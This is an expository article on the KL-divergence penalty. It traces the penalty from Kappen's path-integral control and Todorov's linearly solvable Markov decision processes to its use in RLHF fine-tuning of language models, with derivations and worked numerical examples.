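# The KL penalty from stochastic control to RLHF

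## KL divergence, policies and the penalized objective

A language model is a program that takes any stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it to predict a large body of text. Many then adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this process into three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, fit a reward model to human preferences, and optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. In the last step, developers usually maximize the score minus a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also known as relative entropy, measures this difference.

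Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the penalized objective to work on optimal control by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s, and from there to the fine-tuning of a language model by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. In the control papers, the reference described how a system moves without steering, and the penalty represented the effort of steering it. The formula is the same for language models, but it is less obvious that the same reasons apply. Dymetman also notes that some recent work on training models to reason drops the penalty as needlessly conservative.

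### States, actions and policies

Control theory and reinforcement learning share a basic model, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward or cost for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards and control aims to minimize the expected sum of costs, so the two objectives differ only in sign. The fields also use different terms, and the agent and environment in reinforcement learning are called the controller and plant in control theory (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). A policy, or control law, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

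Picking the cheapest action at each step is not enough, since a cheap move now may lead somewhere expensive. Yet the number of possible futures grows exponentially with time, so nobody can list them all. The standard way out is the cost-to-go v(x), the expected total cost from state x onward under optimal behavior. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, writes the condition that it satisfies, the Bellman equation, as

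v(x) = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + E[v(x′)] }

where ℓ(x, u) is the immediate cost of action u in state x, and E averages over the next state x′. On a map where every move costs 1, v(x) is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and the equation reduces to a familiar fact: that length is 1 plus the smallest length among the neighboring places. Anyone who knows v can act optimally by looking a single step ahead. The difficulty lies in finding v, which appears on both sides of the equation and inside a minimization. For a general MDP the minimization means trying every action in every state. (With rewards, a maximum replaces the minimum and the optimal value replaces the cost-to-go.)

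A language model fits this scheme fairly naturally. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the model's policy as the probability distribution over the next token given the preceding ones. Transitions are deterministic, since the next state is just the current text with the new token appended. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, points out that this can fail when a model calls outside tools, because their output also enters the state and may be random. The reward typically arrives once, at the end of the response.

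One can also treat the entire response as a single action, chosen from a very large set of possible responses. The prompt is then the state, and there are no later actions to plan for. Papers on RLHF switch freely between the token view and the response view, which is possible because of a property of KL divergence.

### How KL divergence measures a departure

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

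KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, under P, of the log ratio of P's probabilities to Q's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, even though the log ratio can be negative for individual outcomes.

KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. If one coin is fair and another lands heads one time in ten, the divergence of the biased coin from the fair one is 0.37 nats, and that of the fair coin from the biased one is 0.51, because the two averages weight the outcomes differently. In the objective the policy comes first and the reference second, so the average runs over what the policy produces. Outcomes that the policy never produces add nothing to the sum. If the policy drops outcomes that make up half of the reference's probability and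 scales up the rest, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence is much larger when the policy produces what the reference almost never does. A policy that always picks a token with a reference probability of one in a million has a divergence of 13.8 nats at that step.

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which KL(P, Q) is infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome to which Q gives none. A policy with a finite penalty therefore stays within what the reference allows. Todorov considered this a benefit because it keeps a controller from jumping straight to the goal or making physically impossible moves. This rule has little effect on language models. The softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, gives every token a nonzero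 probability, so the penalty can be large for some outputs but never rules any out.

The KL divergence between two distributions over responses is the expected sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states for language models. This follows because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. If a model departs from its reference by an average of 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over a 200-token response is 10 nats. The divergence also adds up over steps in an MDP with random transitions, provided that the transition probabilities are the same under the policy and the reference, because they then cancel in the ratio of trajectory probabilities.

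The expected value is an average over texts that the policy generates, so changing the probabilities of an early token also changes what text tends to follow. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the additive formula in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* and show that its gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, contains an extra term for this indirect effect. Estimates of that term from sampled text can be very noisy.

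### The objective and its solution

Write π for the policy, ρ for the reference and r for the reward. The objective is

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π, ρ)

with the expectation taken under π. The penalty coefficient β, which control papers usually write as λ, sets the price of one nat of divergence in units of reward. For language models ρ is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, a pretrained model trained further on demonstrations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as the source of fluency, of the habit of following instructions, and of a prior over reasonable responses.

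With a single decision to make, a few lines of algebra solve the problem exactly. Spelled out over the outcomes y, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) { r(y) − β log [ π(y) / ρ(y) ] }

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / ( ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to 1. Their total is Z = Σ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution,

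π⋆(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π⋆)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π⋆. So π⋆ is the unique optimum, and the best attainable value is β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy.

Todorov obtained the optimal action in an MDP by the same manipulation, and Zhang calls the result classical. The optimal distribution is usually called the Gibbs or tilted distribution. It is an exponential reweighting of the reference, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales them all to sum to 1. If one response scores higher than another by β log 2, its odds against that response are double what they were under the reference. With costs instead of rewards, the factor is exp(−cost/β), and the lowest attainable sum of expected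 cost and KL penalty is −β log of the reference average of that factor. In a multi-step problem, the exponent also includes the next state's cost-to-go, which is how Todorov arrived at a linear Bellman equation.

Even with the formula, the problem is hard for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response, which no one can compute, and a network with a fixed architecture may be unable to represent π⋆. The last form of the objective is still useful because it implies that, among the policies the network can represent, the one that maximizes J is the one with the smallest KL(π, π⋆).

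As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every outcome, so the optimum approaches the reference and the optimal value falls toward the reference's mean reward. As β shrinks toward zero, the optimum concentrates on the outcomes with the highest reward among those with nonzero probability under the reference, and the optimal value rises toward that reward.

When several policies have the same expected reward, the KL penalty favors the one closest to the reference. Dymetman gives a toy case with five outputs whose reference probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are valid and receive a reward of 1; the others receive 0. As β goes to zero, the optimum approaches 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0, which is the reference with the invalid outputs removed and the rest scaled up. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives the first output would do just as well. The penalty breaks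 the tie because the filtered distribution has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference, compared with 2.30 for the single-output policy. This describes the ideal optimum, but Dymetman argues that when a network cannot represent the filtered distribution, lowering β tends to push it toward a handful of valid outputs instead.

### Todorov's coin

Todorov illustrates the trade-off with a coin toss. The coin is fair when left alone, and the controller incurs a loss of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The controller may bias the coin in any way, but this adds a penalty equal to the KL divergence from a fair coin, with a coefficient of 1.

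Exponential reweighting multiplies the probability of heads by exp(−1), or about 0.37, and leaves the probability of tails unchanged. The two weights are then 0.184 and 0.5, so the optimal chance of heads is 0.184/0.684, or 0.27. The divergence at that bias is 0.27 log(0.27/0.5) + 0.73 log(0.73/0.5), about 0.11 nats. Adding the expected cost of 0.27 gives a total of 0.38, which matches the formula for the optimal value, −log 0.684.

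| Chance of heads | Expected cost of the toss | KL cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (coin left alone) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 (optimum) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0 (certain tail) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Making tails certain is worse than doing nothing. The controller is free to do it, and the divergence is finite because a fair coin can land tails, but the last reductions in the chance of heads add more divergence than they save in expected cost. Cutting that chance from 0.01 to 0 saves 0.01 in expected cost and adds 0.056 in divergence. As the chance of heads approaches zero, the divergence added per unit of expected cost saved grows without limit.

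Lowering the coefficient β reduces the optimal probability of heads, but that probability stays above zero for every positive β. It is 0.475 at β = 10 and about one in 22,000 at β = 0.1. Exponential reweighting can make an outcome rarer, but it never eliminates one that the reference allows, as long as the outcome's cost is finite.

### From control to language models

The coin comes with its reference built in, since a coin that nobody touches is fair. Elsewhere someone has to choose what the reference is, and has to have a reason for penalizing divergence from it. Todorov's reason was that the divergence measures how hard the controller pushes the system. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives quite different ones: a model of human preferences may be more accurate on responses like the reference's, and the reference may be a policy already known to be safe. Then there is the matter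 of solving the problem, by formula where one exists and by approximate training where it does not. What is the reference, why penalize divergence from it, and how is the problem solved? The answers changed along the way:

- 2005: Kappen publishes *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, the start of path-integral control.
- 2006: Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, makes the control cost a KL divergence outright, in problems with discrete states.
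- 2010 to 2018: Methods such as relative entropy policy search penalize divergence from an earlier policy.
- 2017 to 2019: Jaques and colleagues take pretrained sequence models as the reference, first for melodies and molecules and then for dialogue.
- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues fine-tune GPT-2, a language model from the company OpenAI, on a reward learned from human comparisons.
- 2020 to 2022: Stiennon and colleagues apply the method to summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues to InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

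## Path-integral control: effort, noise and a linear equation

The Bellman equation describes systems that move in discrete steps. For systems that move continuously, such as a boat in gusty wind or a robot arm, its counterpart is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation, a partial differential equation for the cost-to-go J(x, t) at every state x and time t. It requires that, at each state, J fall over time at a rate equal to the smallest attainable sum of the cost now accruing, the rate at which the system's average motion increases J, and a correction for noise that depends on the curvature of J. At the bottom of a valley in J, a random push in either direction leads uphill, so noise raises the expected future cost there even though the pushes average out to zero.

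Noise makes the equation much harder to solve. The direct method lays a grid over the states and works backward from the final time. With 100 grid points per dimension, a system with three state variables needs a million points, and one with twelve needs 10²⁴. Without noise, one can avoid the grid by computing only the best trajectory from the starting point. A noisy system may end up anywhere, so one trajectory is not enough. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* describes deterministic control as efficient to compute and stochastic control as intractable in high dimensions. The main exception was linear dynamics with quadratic costs, where J is a quadratic function of the state and it is enough to find its coefficients.

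Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, found a much larger class of solvable problems, in which the system can be arbitrarily nonlinear as long as the control acts on it in a simple way.

### Making the equation linear

The system moves according to

dx = (b(x, t) + Bu) dt + dξ

where b is the drift, or average motion when nobody steers, u is the control, B is a matrix that translates controls into motion, and dξ is Gaussian noise with covariance ν dt. The controller minimizes the expected value of

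φ(x(end)) + ∫ ( V(x, t) + ½ uᵀRu ) dt

where φ is the cost of the final state, V is the cost of passing through a state, and R is a matrix that sets the price of effort. The functions b, φ and V are arbitrary. The control has to enter the dynamics linearly and its cost has to be quadratic, so pushing twice as hard costs four times as much.

One dimension with B = 1 is enough to show the steps. The HJB equation is then

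−∂J/∂t = min over u of { ½Ru² + V + (b + u)J′ + ½νJ″ }

with J′ and J″ the first and second derivatives in x. The terms that contain u form a parabola with its minimum at u = −J′/R. The best control therefore pushes downhill on the cost-to-go, harder where the slope is steep and more gently where effort is expensive. Substituting it gives

−∂J/∂t = V + bJ′ − J′²/(2R) + ½νJ″

The minimization has gone, but it leaves behind the square of the unknown slope, so the equation is nonlinear. Now set J = −λ log ψ for some constant λ. Then J′ = −λψ′/ψ and J″ = −λψ″/ψ + λ(ψ′/ψ)². The effort term and the noise term now both contain (ψ′/ψ)², with coefficients −λ²/(2R) and +λν/2. These cancel if λ = νR, and what remains is

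∂ψ/∂t = (V/λ)ψ − bψ′ − ½νψ″

The equation is linear because ψ and its derivatives appear only to the first power. At the final time, ψ equals exp(−φ/λ). The counterpart of ψ in Todorov's theory for discrete states is the desirability function.

### The condition on noise and effort

In one dimension a suitable λ always exists. In several dimensions the cancellation requires

ν = λBR⁻¹Bᵀ

so the noise covariance must be proportional to a matrix that the effort prices determine. If each control pushes along its own axis, the noise variance times the price of effort must be the same number, λ, on every axis. An axis with four times the variance must have a quarter of the price. As the noise on an axis shrinks to zero the price grows without limit, and in a direction with no noise the condition allows no control at all.

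Part of this condition is natural for mechanical systems. The state of a moving mass consists of its position and velocity, and a force acts directly only on the velocity. The condition requires noise to do the same, as random forces would. It also requires control costs to be lower where noise is stronger, which is harder to justify, since a motor does not use less energy because the wind is stronger. Theodorou, Buchli and Schaal (2010), in *A Generalized Path Integral Control Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, defend the assumption on the grounds that large disturbances call for strong corrections, which should then have a low cost, and that it would be unreasonable to assign a high cost to an unreliable control. This argument supports choosing costs of this form when the designer is free to choose, but it is of little help when fuel or wear determines them. The same paper lists removing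 the assumption as future work.

### An average over uncontrolled trajectories

A linear equation of this type has a solution in the form of an average, by a result known as the Feynman–Kac formula:

ψ(x, t) = E₀[ exp( −(φ + ∫V dt)/λ ) ]

E₀ averages over random trajectories that start at x at time t and run with no control. The optimal cost-to-go is −λ log of this average. This is the same formula as for the optimal value under a KL penalty, with whole trajectories in place of single outcomes. Kappen writes the average as an integral over all possible paths, as in quantum mechanics and statistical physics, and the method is named after this integral. In the physical analogy, λ corresponds to temperature.

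So one can estimate the cost-to-go at a point by simulating forward from it, with no grid and no backward pass. Kappen's scheme deletes each simulated trajectory with probability V dt/λ at every step and weights the survivors by exp(−φ/λ). The same simulations also give the optimal control, which is the average of the trajectories' first random pushes, weighted by how well each trajectory turned out.

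But an unsteered system rarely does anything useful. Kappen's test case is a particle that moves forward at constant speed while noise and control act sideways. At time 1 it meets a wall with openings from −6 to −4 and from 6 to 8, and at time 2 it incurs a penalty of ½x² for ending at sideways position x. With ν = 1 and R = 0.1, λ is 0.1. Most simulated particles hit the wall and contribute nothing. The weights of the rest are extremely uneven. A particle that finishes one unit from the target, x = 0, has a weight of exp(−5), or 0.007, and one that finishes two units away has a weight of exp(−20), or two billionths. Of the particles that leave from the inner edge of the nearer opening, only about one in 740 gets within one unit of the target, so a few trajectories determine the whole estimate. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* reports errors in J of up to about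 6 for some starting points, with 100,000 trajectories from each.

Importance sampling reduces the waste by simulating a steered system and adjusting the weights to account for the steering. Kappen first worked out the best noise-free routes, one through each opening, then simulated noisy trajectories around them. With 100 trajectories per starting point, the largest error was about 0.1.

Better steering reduces the number of trajectories the estimate needs. Kappen and Ruiz (2015), in *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference*, prove that the best sampler is the optimal control itself. Under optimal control, low-cost trajectories become more frequent in exact proportion to the extra weight they would otherwise have received, so the corrected weights are all equal and a single trajectory would give the exact answer. Because the optimal control is not known in advance, in practice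 one alternates between using a rough controller to collect samples and using the samples to improve the controller.

### Quadratic effort is a KL divergence

Kappen's cost function penalizes effort rather than KL divergence, but the two penalties are the same under the condition on the noise.

Consider a short step of length h, and write σ² for the noise variance per unit of time. Without control, the next state has a Gaussian distribution with mean m₀ = x + bh and variance σ²h. Control moves the mean to m₁ = x + (b + u)h and leaves the variance alone. At a next state y, the log ratio of the controlled density to the uncontrolled one is

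[ (y − m₀)² − (y − m₁)² ] / (2σ²h)

Under the controlled distribution the first square averages (m₁ − m₀)² + σ²h and the second averages σ²h. The difference is (uh)², so the KL divergence of the controlled step from the uncontrolled one is

(uh)² / (2σ²h) = hu²/(2σ²)

Multiplying the step's KL divergence by λ = σ²R gives ½Ru²h, exactly the effort penalty for that step. With several controls and the same noise on each, ‖u‖² replaces u². Because divergences add over steps, the expected effort penalty along a whole trajectory equals λ times the KL divergence of the controlled trajectories from the uncontrolled ones. Kappen's problem is therefore the KL-penalized objective with the passive dynamics, the motion of the unsteered system, as its reference distribution.

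Path-integral control rules out control in noiseless directions because such control would make the KL divergence infinite. Without control, the system follows its drift exactly in those directions, so any push produces motion that has zero probability under the reference.

In *Relative Entropy and Free Energy Dualities* (2012), Theodorou and Todorov derived the equality directly in continuous time. They used Girsanov's theorem, which gives the ratio of the probabilities of a trajectory under two diffusions with different drifts. The logarithm of this ratio has a term in the squared control and a term proportional to the noise, and the second term averages to zero. They then obtained the optimum without using the HJB equation. As with a single decision, the optimum is the exponential reweighting of the reference, here the uncontrolled trajectories. They checked afterwards that its cost, −λ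 log ψ, satisfies the HJB equation.

In path-integral control, the penalty coefficient λ equals the noise variance times the weight on control effort, so a designer can lower λ only by reducing one of them. If the noise variance doubles and the weight stays the same, λ doubles but the KL divergence caused by a given control input halves, so the penalty on that input is unchanged. Developers who fine-tune a language model have no such physical quantities from which to calculate β.

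### Earlier uses of the transform

This use of the logarithm long predates 2005. Kappen traces it to Schrödinger and the early days of quantum mechanics, and its first use in control theory to Fleming's *Exit Probabilities and Optimal Stochastic Control* (1978).

Fleming, a mathematician at Brown University, used it in the opposite direction, to estimate the probability that a system with weak noise leaves a region through a particular part of its boundary. Such probabilities satisfy a linear equation. Writing g for the solution and ε for the strength of the noise, Fleming set J = −ε log g and obtained a nonlinear equation. This is the dynamic programming equation for the problem of forcing the rare exit at the lowest cost. The running cost is half the squared difference between the chosen drift and the natural one, weighted by the inverse of the noise covariance. Up to the factor ε, that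 is the KL divergence per unit of time, though Fleming did not call it that. Fleming also mentions that Hopf had used a similar transform to solve Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow.

*Optimal control and nonlinear filtering for nondegenerate diffusion processes* (Fleming and Mitter, 1982) extended the connection to filtering, the task of estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements. Kappen and Ruiz credit Fleming and Mitter with observing that, for a class of diffusions, this kind of inference is equivalent to a control problem. Later work on control as probabilistic inference develops this idea. The transform and its link to control thus predate Kappen, whose contribution was to start from control problems that were too large to solve, turn them into sampling problems, and ask how noise changes the best plan.

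### How noise changes the best plan

With a single target, noise may make no difference. If there is no drift and no cost on the way, and the final cost is ½αx², the optimal control is

u = −αx / (R + αT)

where T is the time left. The noise level ν does not appear. A controller that ignored the noise would do just as well.

Two targets are another matter. Kappen shrinks the openings in the wall to two points, at +1 and −1, and finds

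u = (1/T) ( tanh(x/νT) − x )

where T is now the time left until the wall. The tanh term is a weighted average of the two target positions, with each weight proportional to the probability density of drifting there unaided. So the controller steers toward the target it expects to reach, averaged over its uncertainty about which one that will be. Far from the wall the average is near zero and the controller steers for the middle. Close to the wall the nearer target dominates.

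The change happens when the time left, T, equals 1/ν. Near the middle the control is approximately (x/T)(1/νT − 1), which pushes the particle back toward the middle when νT is above 1 and away from it when νT is below 1. At T = 1/ν, the typical random displacement in the time left, √(νT), equals the distance from the middle to either target. Before then, chance may well carry the particle to one side without any control, so effort spent on choosing a side would often be wasted.

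For example, take ν = 1 and a particle at x = 0.5. With two units of time left, the optimal control is −0.13, toward the middle. With half a unit left, it is +0.52, toward the target at +1. A controller designed for no noise would steer toward that target throughout, with controls of 0.25 and 1 at those two times. Physicists call this kind of change symmetry breaking, and Kappen presents it as a consequence of λ's role as a temperature. The exact threshold is specific to this example. Kappen notes that in other problems the best plan could switch back and forth between waiting and committing as time runs out.

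Noise can also change which route is best. In Kappen's example, a drunken spider can get home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. The bridge is shorter and better for a sober spider, but a drunken one sways at random and would probably fall in, so it should walk around. In the simulation, the bridge extends 0.1 to either side of its center line and takes four units of time to cross. At ν = 0.001, the typical sway during an unsteered crossing is 0.06, and the spider should head for the bridge from any starting point nearer to it than the lake's far edge. At ν = 0.1, the sway is 0.6, an unsteered crossing almost certainly ends in the water, and the spider should take the detour. The safest starting point is then some way beyond the lake's edge rather than level with it.

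A calculation based only on the best noise-free routes gives practically the same cost-to-go at both noise levels, because it includes the length of the bridge but not the chance of falling off.

### Learning robot movements from weighted trials

Kappen's examples had one sideways dimension and a known model. Theodorou and colleagues turned the theory into Policy Improvement with Path Integrals (PI²), a learning method for robots with many joints.

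The policy is a set of equations with adjustable parameters θ that generates a desired trajectory for each joint, and an ordinary tracking controller converts the trajectory into motor commands. Since the noise enters only through θ, the method needs no model of the robot's mechanics. Setting θ to zero gives the passive dynamics, but random trials around zero would nearly all be useless in a high-dimensional problem. PI² therefore samples around the current θ:

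1. Run several trials, each with random noise added to θ.
2. For each time step, add up the cost of each trial from that step to the end, and weight the trial by the exponential of minus this cost over λ.
3. Average the noise across the trials with these weights, combine the averages over time steps, and add the result to θ.

The method doesn't require estimating a gradient or setting a learning rate. In practice, it doesn't require setting λ either, because it rescales the costs in each batch so that the best trial has an exponent of 0 and the worst an exponent of −10. This is convenient, but λ then loses its original meaning, because it depends on the spread of costs in the latest batch instead of on noise and effort.

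Theodorou and colleagues compared PI² with three policy-gradient methods, which estimate how the expected cost changes with θ and adjust θ to reduce it. Each method had to learn to move a simulated planar arm through a given point. PI² learned about ten times as fast as the others, and with 50 joints it reached a final cost of about 2,800, compared with 19,500 to 27,000 for the others. On a one-joint version, PoWER, an existing method that weights trials by reward but has a different derivation, performed as well as PI². PI² also often kept working with cost functions that violated the theory's assumptions. Much of the practical benefit may therefore come from averaging successful trials, whether or not the exact link between noise and effort holds.

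In the most demanding test, a simulated robot dog with 12 joints had to jump over a gap. It started from a hand-made demonstration that barely got it across. After about 30 trials, or five updates, it landed about 15 cm farther, with nearly its whole body clear of the gap. The real robot was not available, so the jump was tested only in simulation.

Kappen and Ruiz note that the controllers in this line of robotics work are open-loop, meaning that they apply a fixed sequence of controls whatever state the robot is in. That can be good enough for reaching or grasping, but it fails for unstable systems, which need constant correction. One alternative is to recompute the path integral at every moment from the current state, which requires a model and fast sampling. Kappen and Ruiz report that this approach has been used to control groups of 10 to 20 quadrotors (small four-rotor helicopters)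 in tasks such as flying slowly in a confined area without colliding.

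## Linearly solvable Markov decision processes

A path-integral controller pushes a system in the directions in which noise already pushes it. In a maze or a computer network, which has separate states and no such directions, the controller instead picks from a list of actions such as "go left". Solving the Bellman equation then requires comparing the actions one by one in every state. In 2006 Todorov found a class of discrete-state problems in which an exact formula replaces this comparison and the equation becomes linear. According to *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012), Kappen and Todorov worked independently but built on the same earlier results.

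### Choosing probabilities instead of actions

A minimum over a short list rarely has a formula, because there is nothing to differentiate. Todorov got around this by observing that a label such as "go left" has meaning only through the probabilities it gives to the next states, and probabilities are continuous. The controller can therefore choose the probabilities themselves. In state x it picks a distribution u(x′|x) over next states, at a cost of

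q(x) + KL( u(·|x), p(·|x) )

where q(x) is the cost of being in x and p(x′|x) is the passive dynamics. The state cost can be any function, but u may give probability only to next states that p allows.

On a graph or a grid, Todorov usually takes p to be a random walk. Physics determines how a robot arm moves when its motors are off, but it doesn't make a data packet move randomly between routers, so the reference in discrete problems is already partly a modeling choice.

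Without a penalty on u, the controller would jump to the reachable state with the lowest cost. Todorov argues that since a control acts by changing transition probabilities, its size is naturally the difference between the new probabilities and the old ones, and that KL divergence is the most natural measure of that difference. The KL penalty also makes the minimization convex, so every local minimum is global, and gives the solution as a formula. These mathematical benefits explain the choice better than naturalness does, since many other measures of the difference between two distributions exist.

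Todorov also interprets the KL cost as a price. Before each transition, the controller promises to pay the system log[ u(x′|x) / p(x′|x) ] if the next state is x′. The price is positive for states that the controller has made more likely and negative for states that it has made less likely. A negative price means that the controller collects money. The KL divergence is the controller's expected payment.

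### The linear Bellman equation

With the KL cost written out, the Bellman equation is

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of Σ u(x′|x) { log[ u(x′|x) / p(x′|x) ] + v(x′) }

where the sum runs over the next states. The minimization is a single decision under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1, in which v(x′) is the cost of outcome x′. Its lowest value is minus the log of the average of exp(−v) under p, so

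v(x) = q(x) − log Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′))

Now let z(x) = exp(−v(x)). This is the desirability function, which is large where the cost-to-go is small. Changing the sign of both sides and exponentiating gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

which is linear in z, with one equation per state. At a goal state, z is the exponential of minus the final cost, or 1 if ending there is free. The optimal transitions are an exponential reweighting of the passive ones:

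u⋆(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / Σ p(y|x) z(y)

where y runs over the possible next states. The factor z(x′) is the same wherever the system comes from. Todorov therefore describes the optimal controller as a high-level one, which directs the system toward good states without specifying how to get there. The passive dynamics supply the details of the route.

Todorov believed that the discrete theory had no precursors, but Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, point to a similar model in Kárný's 1996 paper *Towards fully probabilistic control design*, which lacked the complete solution.

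### A two-state example

Take a system with a start state and a goal. At each step from the start, the passive dynamics stay there or reach the goal, with probability 0.5 each. Each step costs 1 and the goal is free, so the goal's desirability is 1. Writing z for the desirability of the start,

z = exp(−1) (0.5z + 0.5)

which gives z = 0.184/0.816 = 0.225. The cost-to-go is −log 0.225, or 1.49, and the optimal chance of reaching the goal on each step is 0.5/(0.5 × 0.225 + 0.5) = 0.816.

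Adding up the costs directly gives the same total. The system reaches the goal with probability 0.816 at each step, so it takes 1/0.816 = 1.225 steps on average, and the expected state cost is 1.225. The KL divergence of each step is 0.816 log(0.816/0.5) + 0.184 log(0.184/0.5) = 0.216, or 0.264 over 1.225 steps, which brings the total to 1.49. Leaving the system alone would cost 2, because it would then take 2 steps on average. Forcing it to the goal at once would cost 1 for the step and log 2 for the divergence, a total of 1.69.

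The control cost is 0.49 when the system reaches the goal and −1 when it stays at the start. A failed step therefore adds nothing to the total, because its control cost cancels the state cost of 1. The successful step adds 1.49, so every run totals 1.49, however long it takes. In every problem of this class, the state cost plus the control cost of a step from x to x′ equals v(x) − v(x′) under the optimal transitions, so the costs along any path to a zero-cost goal add up to the cost-to-go at its start. This is the discrete counterpart of Kappen and Ruiz's result that a single trajectory gives the exact answer under optimal control.

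The KL cost also makes a state better if several good routes lead from it, which Todorov describes as a preference for error tolerance. In his small example graph, one state has two equally good routes to the goal, so the random walk is already optimal there and the KL cost is zero. At another state, the controller has to steer toward a particular neighbor, and the KL cost is 0.6.

### Solving for the desirability function

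Large problems can be solved by Z-iteration, which sets z to 1 everywhere, computes the right-hand side of the linear equation for every state, puts the results back in and repeats. In the two-state example it produces 0.368, 0.252, 0.230 and 0.226, and each round reduces the error by a factor of more than five. Todorov proves that Z-iteration always converges, and that it converges faster when state costs are high or when the passive dynamics often end at a goal. In simulations on random problems, the number of states had no systematic effect on the number of rounds needed.

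Policy iteration, a standard method for general MDPs, alternates between solving a linear system to evaluate the current policy and using the result to improve that policy. Problems in Todorov's class require only one linear solve, which he counts as half a step of policy iteration. The equation stays linear for problems with a fixed end time, and it becomes an eigenvalue problem when the aim is to minimize average cost per step. Discounting later costs, as is common in reinforcement learning, makes the equation nonlinear because z(x′) is then raised to a power.

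A learner that does not know p or q can still estimate z from experience. After a step from x to x′ with state cost q, Z-learning makes the update

z(x) ← (1 − η) z(x) + η exp(−q) z(x′)

where the learning rate η falls over time. The system only has to follow its passive dynamics, yet the estimates approach the desirability under optimal control. Learning is slow, however, when those dynamics are a random walk. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) calls this version naive for that reason and recommends importance sampling, the remedy that Kappen used for path integrals.

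### Tests on learning, routing and repair

Todorov compared Z-learning with Q-learning, which stores a value for every state-action pair instead of one number per state. He used pairs of problems with identical solutions. In both, the system moved between neighboring cells or stayed put on a grid with obstacles, and every step before the goal had a state cost of 1. For Q-learning, each cell had one action with the optimal transition probabilities, plus others that rearranged those probabilities to favor different neighbors. When both learners followed the same random policy, they did equally well on a small grid, but Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one.

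In 2009 Todorov added greedy versions, which mostly or always follow the policy that currently looks best. They learned faster than the random versions, and Z-learning again beat Q-learning. But the test problems favored Z-learning because they belonged to the class it was designed for. Greedy Z-learning also had to know p to correct its weights, while Q-learning needed no model. Todorov wrote that a learner could presumably acquire such a model along the way, but he left this to later work. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* studies the method combined with a learned model for a mobile robot.

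Two other tests used problems from outside the class. The first was finding shortest paths in a graph. If each step has cost ρ and the passive dynamics are a random walk, the cost-to-go v is ρ times the expected number of steps, plus the KL costs. The KL cost of forcing a move to a chosen neighbor is at most the log of the number of neighbors, for any ρ. So as ρ grows, v/ρ approaches the length of the shortest path.

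Todorov tried this on a 2003 map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links, where the true distances to the chosen destination ranged from 1 to 15. With ρ = 40, the estimate exceeded the true distance by less than 1 at every node, so rounding down gave the exact answer. The method was about five times as fast as dynamic programming adapted to the same problem, with both programs equally optimized. Todorov had not yet compared it thoroughly with dedicated shortest-path algorithms. ρ also cannot be too large, because the desirability of a node 15 steps away is roughly exp(−15ρ), which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero at ρ = 70.

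The second test was an ordinary machine-maintenance MDP with a fixed list of actions. The machine's condition is a number from 1 (best) to 100, and running it costs 0.02 times that number at each of 50 time steps. Without repairs, it tends to deteriorate. The owner can spend from 0 to 0.9 on repairs, in steps of 0.1, and each extra 0.1 shifts the distribution of the next condition by one place toward better states. Todorov converts such a problem into a linearly solvable one by solving for a p and a q that give each original action its original cost. He then finds the optimal transition probabilities and picks the available action whose transition probabilities are closest to them.

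The resulting cost-to-go matched the true one with an R² of 0.993. The policy performed 0.9% worse than the optimal policy, compared with 64% worse for a random policy. An earlier test on a grid with random action costs gave an R² of 0.986. Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error, so these results show only that the approximation can be very good. In this method, p is also chosen to make the KL costs match the repair costs, so it no longer describes how the machine behaves when nobody repairs it.

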